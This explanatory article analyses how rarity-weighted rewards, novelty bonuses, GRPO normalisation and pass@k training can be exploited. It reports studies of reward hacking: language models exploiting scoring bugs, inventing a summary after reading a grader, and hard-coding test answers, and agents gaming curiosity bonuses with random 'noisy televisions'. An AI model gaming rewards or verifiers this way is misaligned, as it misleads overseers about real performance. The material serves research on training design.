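# How agents exploit rewards that pay heavily for rare outcomes

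## Why pay more for rare outcomes?

A rarity-weighted reward is larger for less frequent outcomes. Researchers use such rewards to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems. For example, a game-playing program may earn extra points for reaching a screen it has not seen before, and a language model may earn a higher score for a correct solution that few of its other attempts used. Companies also offer them to people through bug bounties, which pay the most for the most severe security flaws. In all these schemes, a few rewards can make up most of the total. An agent (any AI system or person that chooses actions to earn a reward) therefore gains a lot from anything counted as a rare outcome, including outcomes the designer never meant to reward.

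### Reward, policy and specification gaming

Most of the AI cases come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The rule it uses to pick actions is called its policy, and in current systems this is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. Nobody tells the agent which action is right, so it must split its effort between actions that have earned reward before and actions it has never tried. A bonus for rarity shifts more of that effort to untried actions.

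The reward is only the designer's description of the goal, and the description can be wrong. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm collected the reward by flipping the red block upside down. Many papers call this reward hacking, though some, such as *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), use that name only for exploits aimed at the measuring mechanism itself.

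Skalse, Howe and colleagues give a formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy reward, which the agent actually earns. The pair is hackable if the two rewards rank some two policies in opposite orders. Suppose a householder values cleaning each of three rooms equally but rewards a robot only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning the attic alone earns 1 under the proxy, and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 0, but their true values to the householder are 1 and 2. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may choose among all policies, including those that act at random, a pair avoids such reversals only if both rewards rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. The proof shows that every other pair has a reversal, but not that training will find it. A designer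 who rewards rarity as a stand-in for value therefore cannot assume that a policy that earns more reward is also more valuable.

Agents do find such reversals in practice. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested leading language models in eight settings where they could score well by unintended means. Every model did so at least some of the time in most of the settings. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks also raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170% across four before-and-after pairs of openly available models. The newest systems may do better. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

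### The parts of a rarity-weighted reward

The designer of a rarity-weighted reward must decide what to count, how to estimate its frequency, and how the reward should depend on that frequency. The designer might count game states, final answers, words, solution methods or software bugs. This choice matters because an outcome can be rare under one description and common under another.

An early design for video games shows all of these decisions. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, counted game states, meaning roughly what is on the screen. A plain tally fails here, since almost no screen ever recurs exactly and nearly every count is zero. They estimated a "pseudo-count" instead, using a density model, a program that assigns each screen a probability based on the screens before it. The method compares the probability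 of a screen just before the model learns from it (ρ) and just after (ρ′), and asks what count would explain the change:

pseudo-count = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If one viewing raises the screen's probability from 0.010 to 0.020, the pseudo-count is about 1, and the screen is nearly new. If it raises the probability only to 0.011, the pseudo-count is about 10. The bonus was 0.05 divided by the square root of the pseudo-count, with 0.01 first added to the count so that a brand-new screen earned 0.5 rather than an infinite amount.

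The agent received this bonus on top of the game's own points. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gives the general form as r = e + β·i, where e is the task reward, i is the novelty bonus, and β weights the bonus relative to the task reward.

Researchers count other things when they train language models. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, count final answers to mathematics questions. This is feasible because even many attempts at one question yield fewer than 50 different answers on average. An answer that the model has already given N times to a question earns a bonus of 1/√N, capped at 1, on top of the reward for being correct. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, count solution strategies. A second, larger language model reads eight attempts at a problem and groups those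 that follow the same plan. The training signal for each attempt is then multiplied by 1/f^α, where f is the size of its group and α is a setting between 0 and 1. Unusual attempts benefit only if they are correct. With α at 1, a correct attempt keeps its full weight if no other attempt followed the same plan, and an eighth of it if all eight did.

The amount at stake depends on the curve. The table compares four common curves for outcomes of different frequency. Here p is the outcome's frequency, n is the number of times it has occurred in 10,000 attempts, logarithms are natural, and the prize is 1 unit.

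| Curve | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Rarest ÷ commonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/p | 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 1/√n | 0.014 | 0.1 | 1 | 71 |
| −log p | 0.69 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13 |
| Fixed prize, first finder only | 1, then 0 | 1, then 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the first finder of any outcome gets the same prize and later finders get nothing, so the average payment per occurrence is 1/n. That average is 0.0002 for the most common outcome in the table and 1 for the rarest, the same 5,000-fold ratio as in the first row.

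The square root has a theoretical basis. After an agent has tried an action n times, its uncertainty about the action's value is proportional to 1/√n, so a bonus of that shape is proportional to the uncertainty that remains. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that this bonus balances exploring against collecting known rewards almost optimally in small worlds where an agent can list every state. Bellemare and colleagues cite a further result that with a bonus that falls as fast as 1/n, the agent explores too little to guarantee near-optimal behaviour. These arguments cover exploration in reinforcement learning and don't support a 1/p score for unusual words or any particular size of prize.

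### What designers want from them

The oldest reason is that an agent may never reach its goal by chance. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* the player must cross rooms full of traps before earning any points, and most agents published before 2016 scored close to zero. Bellemare and colleagues trained an agent with the pseudo-count bonus, and it learned to pass reliably through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms.

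Language models face the same obstacle on hard problems. A common method, group-relative training (GRPO), samples several answers to one prompt and scores each against the group's average. When every answer is wrong, every score equals the average, so the model has nothing to learn from. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) reports that GRPO brought little or no improvement on hard problems, defined as those a model fails 64 times out of 64. (If each attempt had one chance in 1,000 of succeeding, 64 attempts would produce a success only about 6% of the time.) In a controlled simulation in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), ordinary GRPO reached 99.1% accuracy on easy problems but stayed at 0.0% on problems that required four difficult decisions.

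A bonus for unfamiliar answers gives the model some signal in that situation, because wrong answers that would otherwise all score the same get different scores. Hints are another remedy. In the same simulation, which used hints, an average of 7.4 verified successes per training run was enough to raise accuracy on the hard problems to 99.5%. Song and colleagues found that their simplest bonus consistently helped the model during training but did not consistently help it on new test questions.

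A second reason is that trained models tend to settle on one kind of answer. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from Olmo 3, an open language model, at successive stages of training. By their measure, the original model's 16 answers amounted to about 3.4 distinct ones. After the full training sequence, the figure was about 1.8, or 1.3 on school mathematics. This loss of variety hurts people who sample many answers hoping one is right, and people who want varied stories.

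It is less clear how much reinforcement learning contributes to the loss of variety. In the Olmo 3 models, most of the loss came earlier, when the developers trained the model to imitate example answers. That stage removed 62% of the variety in one version and 38% in another, while versions that skipped it and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average. Song and colleagues, however, found that reinforcement learning narrowed the range of answers in Llama and Qwen models, even on questions the model had not yet solved. Some narrowing is desirable, because wrong answers vary a lot and good training removes them. Karouzos and colleagues estimated that 38% of the loss remained among correct answers on a set of programming problems, and 83% on a test of following instructions.

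The broadest version of the claim, that different models give much the same answers, is in dispute. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended questions, and found that the 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight different models on average. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object that the baseline was answers to unrelated questions, and any two answers to the same question will look alike compared with those. Their reanalysis still found some similarity, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. They also found that changing the prompt reliably raises measured variety. Karouzos and colleagues had concluded that changes made after training cannot restore lost variety on their own, but the change they tested was switching off the model's written reasoning.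 If a better prompt can restore most of the variety, the case for rewarding variety during training is weaker.

The remaining reason to pay more for rare outcomes is to encourage testers to find rare failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas deployed language models handle billions a day. A fault that appears once in a million queries has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000, but will appear about 1,000 times a day in a service that answers a billion. Testers who earn the same for every fault will reasonably report the common ones, because finding a one-in-a-million fault by blind search takes a million tries on average. A payment that rises with rarity compensates them for the longer search.

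Paying more for rare outcomes helps find faults but doesn't measure how common they are. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about automated searches for model failures, which concentrate on the prompts most likely to cause trouble and so don't measure how often ordinary prompts would. The paper's method estimates that probability by working through stages of increasing severity and multiplying the chances of passing from each stage to the next. For example, if each of three steps has a one in ten chance, the overall probability is one in a thousand.

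### How agents exploit them

The most direct route is to fake the outcome. The agent presents something that did not happen, and the verifier (the program, model or person that judges whether an outcome is real) accepts it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that obtained impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code, without solving the task. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, in one of their settings, asked for a summary of an article whose file was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading program, saw that it checked only the format, and invented a summary. Neither case involved a bonus for rarity. Such a bonus increases the incentive to fake, because a genuine one-in-10,000 outcome takes thousands of attempts and a convincing fake may take one.

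An agent can also produce outcomes that are real and rare but worthless. A string of random letters is almost certainly unique, and an agent that earns a bonus for new sights can sit in front of a television showing static, which is known as the "noisy television" problem. Skalse and colleagues mention a human example, in which universities turn away their most qualified applicants to look more selective and climb the rankings. The low admission rate is real, but it is no longer evidence of the university's quality. To guard against what they call "bonus hacking," Song and colleagues exclude the words of the final answer from the training update, so that the bonus reinforces only the reasoning that led to the answer.

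The last method is to distort the frequency count so that something common registers as rare. Hu and colleagues give the example of two solutions to x² − 5x + 6 = 0 that both apply the quadratic formula, one showing every step and the other skipping to the end. A measure based on wording can treat them as different, though only a solution by factoring would be a new idea. Hu and colleagues use a judge model to catch this, but an agent may be able to fool the judge. Estimated counts can also be wrong even when the agent does nothing to distort them. Bellemare and colleagues found that their pseudo-counts in the game *Freeway* were only a fraction of the true counts, and that the ratio between a common event and a rare one was also off. The counting period matters too. Hu and colleagues count within a single batch of eight attempts, so a strategy that appears exactly once in every batch earns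 the full weight for rarity each time, even if the model has used it thousands of times before.

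## Why do rare payments dominate learning?

Suppose a real event occurs once in 10,000 attempts and earns a reward of 10,000. The verifier detects every real event, but once in 1,000 attempts it also reports an event that didn't happen. Real events then add 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 to the average reward per attempt, and false positives add 10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10. False positives therefore supply 10/11 of the expected reward, or about 91%, even though the verifier is correct on 99.9% of attempts.

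If the event's frequency is p and the verifier's false-alarm rate is f, errors make up f/(f + p) of the payments, whatever the size of the prize. But a larger prize makes those payments matter more relative to everything else the agent could earn. At a prize of 1, real and false claims together bring in an average of 0.0011 per attempt, which is negligible next to a routine task that pays 1 every time. At a prize of 10,000, they bring in 11, so the agent does best to pursue them, and most of the reward it collects comes from verifier errors.

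An agent that can influence the verifier also has an incentive to cause false alarms. Raising the false-alarm rate from 1 to 2 in 1,000 adds 10 to the average reward per attempt. To gain as much from real events, the agent would have to make them eleven times as frequent. To keep false alarms to a tenth of all payments, a designer needs a verifier that produces at most one in 90,000 attempts.

Payments this rare are also hard to learn from. The agent has a one in three chance of receiving nothing in 1,000 attempts, and estimating the average reward to within about 10% takes about 90,000. A learning algorithm changes the policy long before that, reinforcing whatever the agent happened to be doing when a payment arrived, even though ten out of eleven payments are errors.

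### Heavy-tailed errors

As a safeguard, developers often keep the trained model close to the original by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence, Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities P have moved from the original's Q. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail when the reward contains heavy-tailed errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Formally, e^(tx) × Pr(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. When two independent draws from such a distribution have a large sum, one extreme draw usually accounts for most of it.

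The proof uses a policy that behaves like the original model nearly all the time. With a small probability c/t, the policy produces an output whose reward exceeds a high threshold t, which adds at least about c to the average reward. Its KL divergence from the original model is at most roughly c/t times the logarithm of 1/q, where q is the original model's probability of exceeding t. For a heavy-tailed reward, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

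For example, suppose the original model exceeds a reward of x with probability 1/x². To raise the average reward by 10 through outputs with rewards of at least 10,000, the new policy must produce them once in 1,000 attempts, up from once in 100 million. Its KL divergence from the original model is then only about 0.01. With a threshold of 1,000,000, the same gain requires a divergence of only about 0.00015. If the probability instead fell exponentially, as e^(−x), the divergence would be about 10 at both thresholds.

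If true usefulness is light-tailed, a policy this close to the original can't be much more useful than the original, so almost all of the extra reward is error. The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the finished output and that the original model's average reward is finite, but not that errors are independent of usefulness. It shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to end with both the reward and the KL divergence growing large. They also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, relaxing the penalty lets usefulness rise without limit, but they note that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice.

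Their tests of two open reward models, programs that score text in place of human raters, mostly pointed to light tails. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 passages written by a Llama model roughly followed a normal distribution, though its scores for random strings were harder to classify. A search for high-scoring strings also found little to exploit. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

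A rarity-weighted reward can create the heavy tail by itself. Suppose outcomes have frequencies 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the reward for an outcome with frequency p is 1/p, the chance of a reward of at least x falls roughly as 1/x, as in the St. Petersburg lottery, a coin-tossing game with an infinite average prize. If the reward is −log p, that chance falls exponentially. A false claim of a rare outcome earns as much as a real one, so errors tend to follow the same distribution as the rewards. A designer who chooses 1/p over −log p may therefore create the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues did not find in ordinary reward models. Strictly, a finite list of outcomes has a largest reward and so no heavy tail, but that reward may be too large for the limit to help.

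Later experiments tested whether the penalty helps with ordinary rewards and whether limiting the reward is enough. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) rewarded an image generator for accurately rendering requested text. Without a penalty, text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.92, but the images' score on HPSv3, a model of human preferences, fell from 9.70 to 8.32. With a small KL penalty, the preference score was 9.89, but learning was slower, and text accuracy reached only 0.86 in the same number of steps. He and colleagues avoided most of this slowdown by penalizing only the roughly 10% of images whose reward looked most suspicious compared with the scores of two other reward models, and by letting the reference model update during training. Together with a bonus for varied images, these changes gave a text accuracy of 0.92 and a preference score of 9.75.

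Limiting the size of rewards is not enough to prevent exploitation. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes experiments with a verifier that accepts or rejects each answer, so no single error can earn an extreme reward. Over 20 rounds of training, the share of answers that the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Incorrect answers rose from 56.2% to 97.8% of those accepted. These errors were common from the start, so the agent learned to exploit them from ordinary rewards rather than rare, extreme ones.

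### How GRPO weights a rare success

Some training methods favour rare successes even when every success earns the same reward. GRPO, the group-relative method introduced earlier, is one of them. For each prompt it works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of G answers.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward.
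4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ from one another. The outcome is the answer's advantage.
5. It makes every word of an answer with a positive advantage more likely, and every word of an answer with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage. Further terms limit the size of each step.

Suppose a fraction p of the answers succeed. The average reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). A success scores 1 − p above the average, so its advantage is

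(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

A failure scores p below the average, which gives it an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)). A lone success among 8 answers gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, and a lone success among 16 gets √15, or about 3.87. When half of the answers succeed, each success gets 1. The table shows the values for a group of 8.

| Successes in 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Success, without the division |
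|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

Subtracting the average creates part of the preference for rare successes, since even in the last column a lone success gets 1.75 times as much as each of four successes. The division strengthens this preference. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), leaving the division out shrinks the advantage nearly threefold in groups of 8 and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128.

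Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the effect of the reward's size. If a lone success gets a reward of 10,000 instead of 1, its advantage is still 2.65. For the same reason, the division can undo a limit that a designer has placed on the reward. A large reward causes harm when other answers in the group get smaller rewards. Suppose one answer gets 10,000, three get 1 and four get 0. The standard deviation is about 3,307, so the top answer has an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven each have an advantage of about −0.378. Training therefore discourages the three ordinary correct answers almost as strongly as the four wrong ones.

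Each rare success gets a high advantage, but there are so few successes that their total effect isn't large. If a fraction p of the answers succeed, each success has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), so together they contribute p × √((1 − p)/p) = √(p(1 − p)). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves a version of this that holds exactly for every group. The change to the model equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average direction that makes the correct answers more likely and the average direction that makes the wrong ones more likely.

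This total push is 0.5 when half the answers succeed, 0.1 when one in 100 does, and 0.01 when one in 10,000 does. Without the division, it would be p(1 − p), which is 0.25, 0.0099 and 0.0001 in the same three cases. From the first case to the last, the push shrinks 50-fold with the division and 2,500-fold without it. GRPO thus offsets only part of the disadvantage of rare successes. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) concludes that when most prompts in a dataset are hard, the easier ones still improve faster.

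Those figures are based on very large groups. In a group of 8, a success that occurs once in 10,000 answers will almost never appear, so most groups give the model nothing to learn from. Bay and Yearick applied their formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates for a Llama model. With groups of 8, 44% of prompts would yield no signal, because the answers would be all correct or all wrong. With groups of 64, the figure would still be 17%.

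*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) gives the average effect once these empty groups are included. The weight on a small improvement in solve rate lies between 2(G − 1)/G and √(G − 1). For groups of 8, the formula gives 1.86 at a solve rate of one half and approaches 2.65 as success becomes very rare, so the hidden rarity weight is at most about 1.4 to 1. For groups of 64, it reaches about 4 to 1. Both ratios are small compared with the 5,000 to 1 of an explicit 1/p reward. But the weight is applied unevenly, because on a very hard problem nearly every group changes nothing, and then one accepted answer gets an advantage of 2.65 or more.

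That answer may well be a false claim. The advantage depends on whether the verifier accepted the answer, and on a problem that the model can't solve, every accepted answer is an error. As p falls and f stays the same, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, f/(f + p), approaches 1. The rarest acceptances therefore get the largest advantages and are also the most likely to be wrong.

### Training on pass@k

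Pass@k, another common objective, has a much steeper rarity weight. It is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, or 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. It suits a user who can check several attempts and keep the best. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) describes how to train for it by transforming the rewards of a group of answers before an ordinary update.

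When a problem's solve rate p rises slightly, pass@k rises k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much, and this factor is the problem's weight in training. With k = 8, the weight is nearly 8 when success is very rare, 3.1 when one attempt in eight succeeds, and 0.06 when half succeed. An improvement on a problem the model almost never solves counts about 128 times as much as an equal improvement on one it solves half the time. *RSPO* (2025) derives the same weight and compares it with ordinary training, where the weight is always 1. Compared with ordinary training, pass@k with k = 8 gives more weight to problems with a solve rate below about 26% and less to the rest.

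The weight never exceeds k, whereas a 1/p reward grows without limit as successes become rarer. The total push again shrinks when successes are very rare. The same reasoning as for GRPO gives a total of k·p(1 − p)^k, which for k = 8 peaks when one attempt in nine succeeds. At a solve rate of one in 10,000, it is only about 0.0008, eight times the value for ordinary training.

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) identifies a drawback that arises even with a perfect verifier. All prompts share the same model parameters, so a change that helps the hardest prompts may harm easier ones. Because pass@k gives the hard prompts so much weight, training can raise pass@k while lowering pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Verifier errors add to the problem. If a model never solves a problem but the verifier wrongly accepts one in 1,000 of its answers, pass@8 training gives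 those answers nearly the full weight of 8.

The two methods can also be combined. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) analyses a version of GRPO for pass@k and finds that it sharply reduces the influence of problems with medium or high solve rates, so even more of the training signal comes from hard problems.

### Do these weights amplify noise and exploits?

The clearest mechanism involves rewards that barely differ. Suppose a reward model gives half of a group of images 0.801 and the other half 0.799. The standard deviation is 0.001, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half had earned 1 and half 0. A difference that may be meaningless therefore produces a full-sized update. He et al. identify this as a cause of reward hacking in image generation, where reward models often give similar images nearly the same score.

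He and colleagues tested the idea by removing the division. This barely affected the trained task, where text accuracy after training was 0.92, compared with 0.93 with the division. An aesthetic score that started at 5.07 ended at 4.88 instead of 4.67, so about half of the damage disappeared. The preference score, which started at 9.70, improved less, ending at 8.32 instead of 8.11. On a second task, which tested whether images contained the right objects in the right arrangement, the preference score fell to 6.73 with the division and 6.91 without it. Amplified noise explains some of the hacking in these experiments, but most of the damage remained without the division.

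*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof of the noise problem, treating the reward as a part that depends on the answer plus a random part. After the division, the error in the estimated update has a lower limit proportional to the random part's share of the reward's variance. If answers differ little in quality, noise makes up most of the variance, and the division scales it up to full size. The limit is zero for a verifier that always gives the same verdict on the same answer, so the proof covers random errors but not a loophole that works every time.

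Wang and colleagues also trained a model on the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban* in four separate runs, each using only prompts with a certain level of reward variance. The run with the highest variance reached a success rate of 21.1%, and the others reached 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%. The model evidently learns less from prompts on which all attempts earn nearly the same reward. The experiment didn't compare runs with and without the division, so it can't show how much of the difference the division caused.

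An exploit that works reliably can come to dominate training even if it is rare at first. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 GRPO runs on programming problems with deliberate flaws in the grading. In one setting the model could write its own test function, and in the other it could pass by hard-coding the answers to visible examples. In the second setting, clear hard-coding was much rarer at the start than ordinary incorrect code that happened to pass the visible examples, but hard-coding eventually dominated training.

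Deng and colleagues measured the first training step at which at least half of the answers were hacks. Generating more answers per prompt could make hacks reach that threshold earlier, which they attribute to a larger sample being more likely to contain a rare exploit. An exploit that appears once in 1,000 answers has a 1.6% chance of appearing in a group of 16 and a 6.2% chance in a group of 64. The way GRPO calculates advantages may also contribute, because an exploit that is the only successful answer gets an advantage of 3.87 in the smaller group and 7.94 in the larger. Deng and colleagues did not separate the two effects. They also found that hacks did not necessarily reach the threshold earlier when the initial rate of hacking was higher, and that repeated runs of the same setup differed.

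Competition from honest solutions seems to affect how soon hacking takes over. Hacking took over earlier when easy problems came first than under many other orderings, possibly because the hard problems were then grouped at the end, where few correct answers competed with the hacks. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes two small models that were allowed to rewrite their tests. Most of their early attempts to cheat failed because their code could not pass even the tests they had written. They also rarely solved medium and hard problems honestly, so any hack that succeeded had few correct answers to compete with.

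Harder problems may lead to more false claims as well as fewer real successes. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave five language models puzzles at five levels of difficulty, with a hidden solution file and an exploitable bug within reach. Most of the models cheated more often as the puzzles got harder. The experiment involved no training, but it suggests that f can rise as p falls, which would increase the error share f/(f + p) faster than if the false-alarm rate were fixed.

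Rare exploits do not always grow. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight models learned to exploit a flawed reward when GRPO began from their standard versions. After imitation training that primed them to hack, two other models went from almost no hacking to peaks of 80–90%, while Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout. A model has to produce an exploit before any weighting can strengthen it. These studies also can't establish that the hidden rarity weight caused the growth seen under GRPO, because they include no matching runs without the division. Any method that reinforces accepted answers would strengthen a working exploit to some degree.

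### The case for keeping the division

The main argument for dividing by the standard deviation is that hard problems otherwise improve very slowly. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts, with starting solve rates taken from the mathematics dataset. In 150 steps, GRPO raised the average solve rate of the hardest quarter to 0.99, while Dr. GRPO, a version that omits the division, raised it to 0.88. Interference between prompts and verifier errors both make rarity weights risky, but the simulation included neither. It replaced the language model with a separate adjustable number for each prompt, so training on one prompt could not affect another.

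Experiments with real language models have given mixed results. *RAGEN-2* (Wang and colleagues) compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on four tasks. On *FrozenLake*, a navigation game that gives a reward only for reaching the goal, GRPO's success rate peaked at 70.9% and Dr. GRPO's at 23.2%. On the other three tasks, the two were within a percentage point of each other. *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a second model to predict each prompt's solve rate, then subtracted that prediction from the reward without dividing. On mathematics tests, this method averaged 48.1% with a small model and 58.1% with a larger one, compared with 47.1% and 57.4% for GRPO. It differs from GRPO in other ways too, but it shows that a method can perform well on problems of this kind without the division.

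The choice therefore depends on the verifier's accuracy. If the verifier is nearly always right, a lone success on a hard problem is informative, and the extra weight speeds up learning. If its false-alarm rate is close to the model's true solve rate, about half of those lone successes are errors, and the division gives them the same extra weight. A variant called DAPO discards groups in which every answer has the same reward. This saves computation but doesn't filter out these errors, because a group with one wrongly rewarded answer has the same rewards as a group with one real success.

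## How do exploring agents exploit novelty bonuses?

A formula computes a novelty bonus directly from what the agent observes, so there is no verifier for the agent to deceive with a false claim. The agent can still collect the bonus without exploring if it finds something that the formula repeatedly scores as new. Most documented cases come from video games and simulated mazes, where researchers can compare the bonus an agent earned with how much of the world it visited.

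### How the bonuses work

The simplest novelty bonus is β/√n on the nth visit to a state, where β sets its size. If β is 0.05, the first visit earns 0.05 and the hundredth earns 0.005. A hundred visits to one state earn about 0.93 in total, whereas one visit to each of a hundred states earns 5. Bellemare and colleagues took this formula from a 2008 method by Strehl and Littman, which adds the bonus to the agent's estimate of an action's reward.

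A prediction-error bonus, which researchers often call curiosity, pays the agent for events it failed to predict. In the version tested by Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, each step works as follows:

1. A network converts the current screen into a list of numbers, its features.
2. A forward model takes those features and the agent's action, and predicts the features of the next screen.
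3. The agent acts, and the first network computes the features of the screen that actually follows.
4. The agent earns the squared distance between the prediction and the result.
5. The forward model trains on what happened, so a similar event should earn less next time.

Burda and colleagues trained agents on this bonus alone, without the games' own points. One version still scored higher than random play in 75% of 48 Atari games. The researchers suggest that designers lay out their games so that new sights lead players towards the goal.

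A prediction can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to novelty, because the event is random or the model lacks information it needs. Random network distillation (RND), which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoids both problems by changing what the agent predicts. A target network with random, fixed weights converts each screen into a list of numbers. A predictor network trains to reproduce those numbers on the screens the agent visits, and the bonus is its squared error. The target always gives the same output for the same screen, so the task contains no randomness. The predictor's error is low on screens like those it has trained on and high on unfamiliar ones. In a test on handwritten digits, its error on one kind of digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose.

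### The noisy television problem

A prediction-error bonus works only if experience improves the predictions. Suppose the forward model has to predict a fair coin, with tails as 0 and heads as 1. Its best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every flip, however many flips the agent has seen. A corridor the model has learned to predict earns the agent no bonus, so the agent does best to stay with the coin. The television static mentioned earlier has the same effect, as does a television that switches to a random channel whenever the agent presses a button.

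A count bonus decays slowly if the source has many different outcomes. After n observations, a screen that always looks the same has given the agent a total bonus of about 2β√n. A television with k equally common pictures has given about 2β√(kn), which is √k times as much. If every picture is new, the agent receives the full β each time.

Whether the agent gives up its task depends on how the bonuses compare with the task reward. Reinforcement learning usually discounts the future, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t for some γ below 1. A loop that gives a bonus of b at every step forever is then worth b/(1 − γ). The blog post *Goal Hijacking* compares that sum with the reward for reaching a goal that ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, a loop that gives 0.02 per step is worth 0.02/0.01 = 2. If the goal is worth 1 and reaching it stops the bonuses, the agent gets more reward by staying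 in the loop, even when the goal is right next to it.

The designer would have to raise the goal's reward above 2 or cut the loop's bonus below 0.01 per step. A discount closer to 1 helps an agent plan further ahead but makes this problem worse. At 0.999, the loop is worth 20. If the bonus instead fell as 0.02/√n, the loop would be worth only about 0.33 at a discount of 0.99, and the agent would prefer the goal.

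The comparison also depends on the bonuses ending when the agent reaches the goal. In their RND experiments, Burda and colleagues let future bonuses count even after "game over". They did not do the same for the game's own points. If they had, an agent could have collected an easy reward near the start, died on purpose and repeated this indefinitely.

### Documented cases

Burda and colleagues had not noticed the television problem in the games of their large-scale study, so they built a test for it. The agent started in a simulated maze of nine rooms, in the room farthest from a goal that gave a reward of 1. It never found the goal without a bonus, but with a prediction-error bonus it typically learned to reach the goal every time. They then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal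 consistently in long runs.

These agents exploited the novelty bonus by changing the TV channel, which earned them a reward for surprise but taught them nothing about the maze. One version used features trained to represent what the agent can control, which should filter out irrelevant noise, but it slowed down too. The agent controlled when the channel changed, though not which picture appeared.

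The same problem appeared in a game without a television. In the RND experiments, Burda and colleagues also trained an agent on *Montezuma's Revenge* with an ordinary prediction-error bonus, and it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. For a different purpose, the researchers had set the game to repeat the agent's previous action at random, so near a doorway the forward model couldn't predict which room the next step would end in. The agent used this randomness to game the bonus. Its final average score was 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus and 8,152 for one with RND.

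Once the RND agent had collected all the points it knew how to get reliably, it often kept playing with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. If so, the bonus was working as intended, since it rewards rarely seen states.

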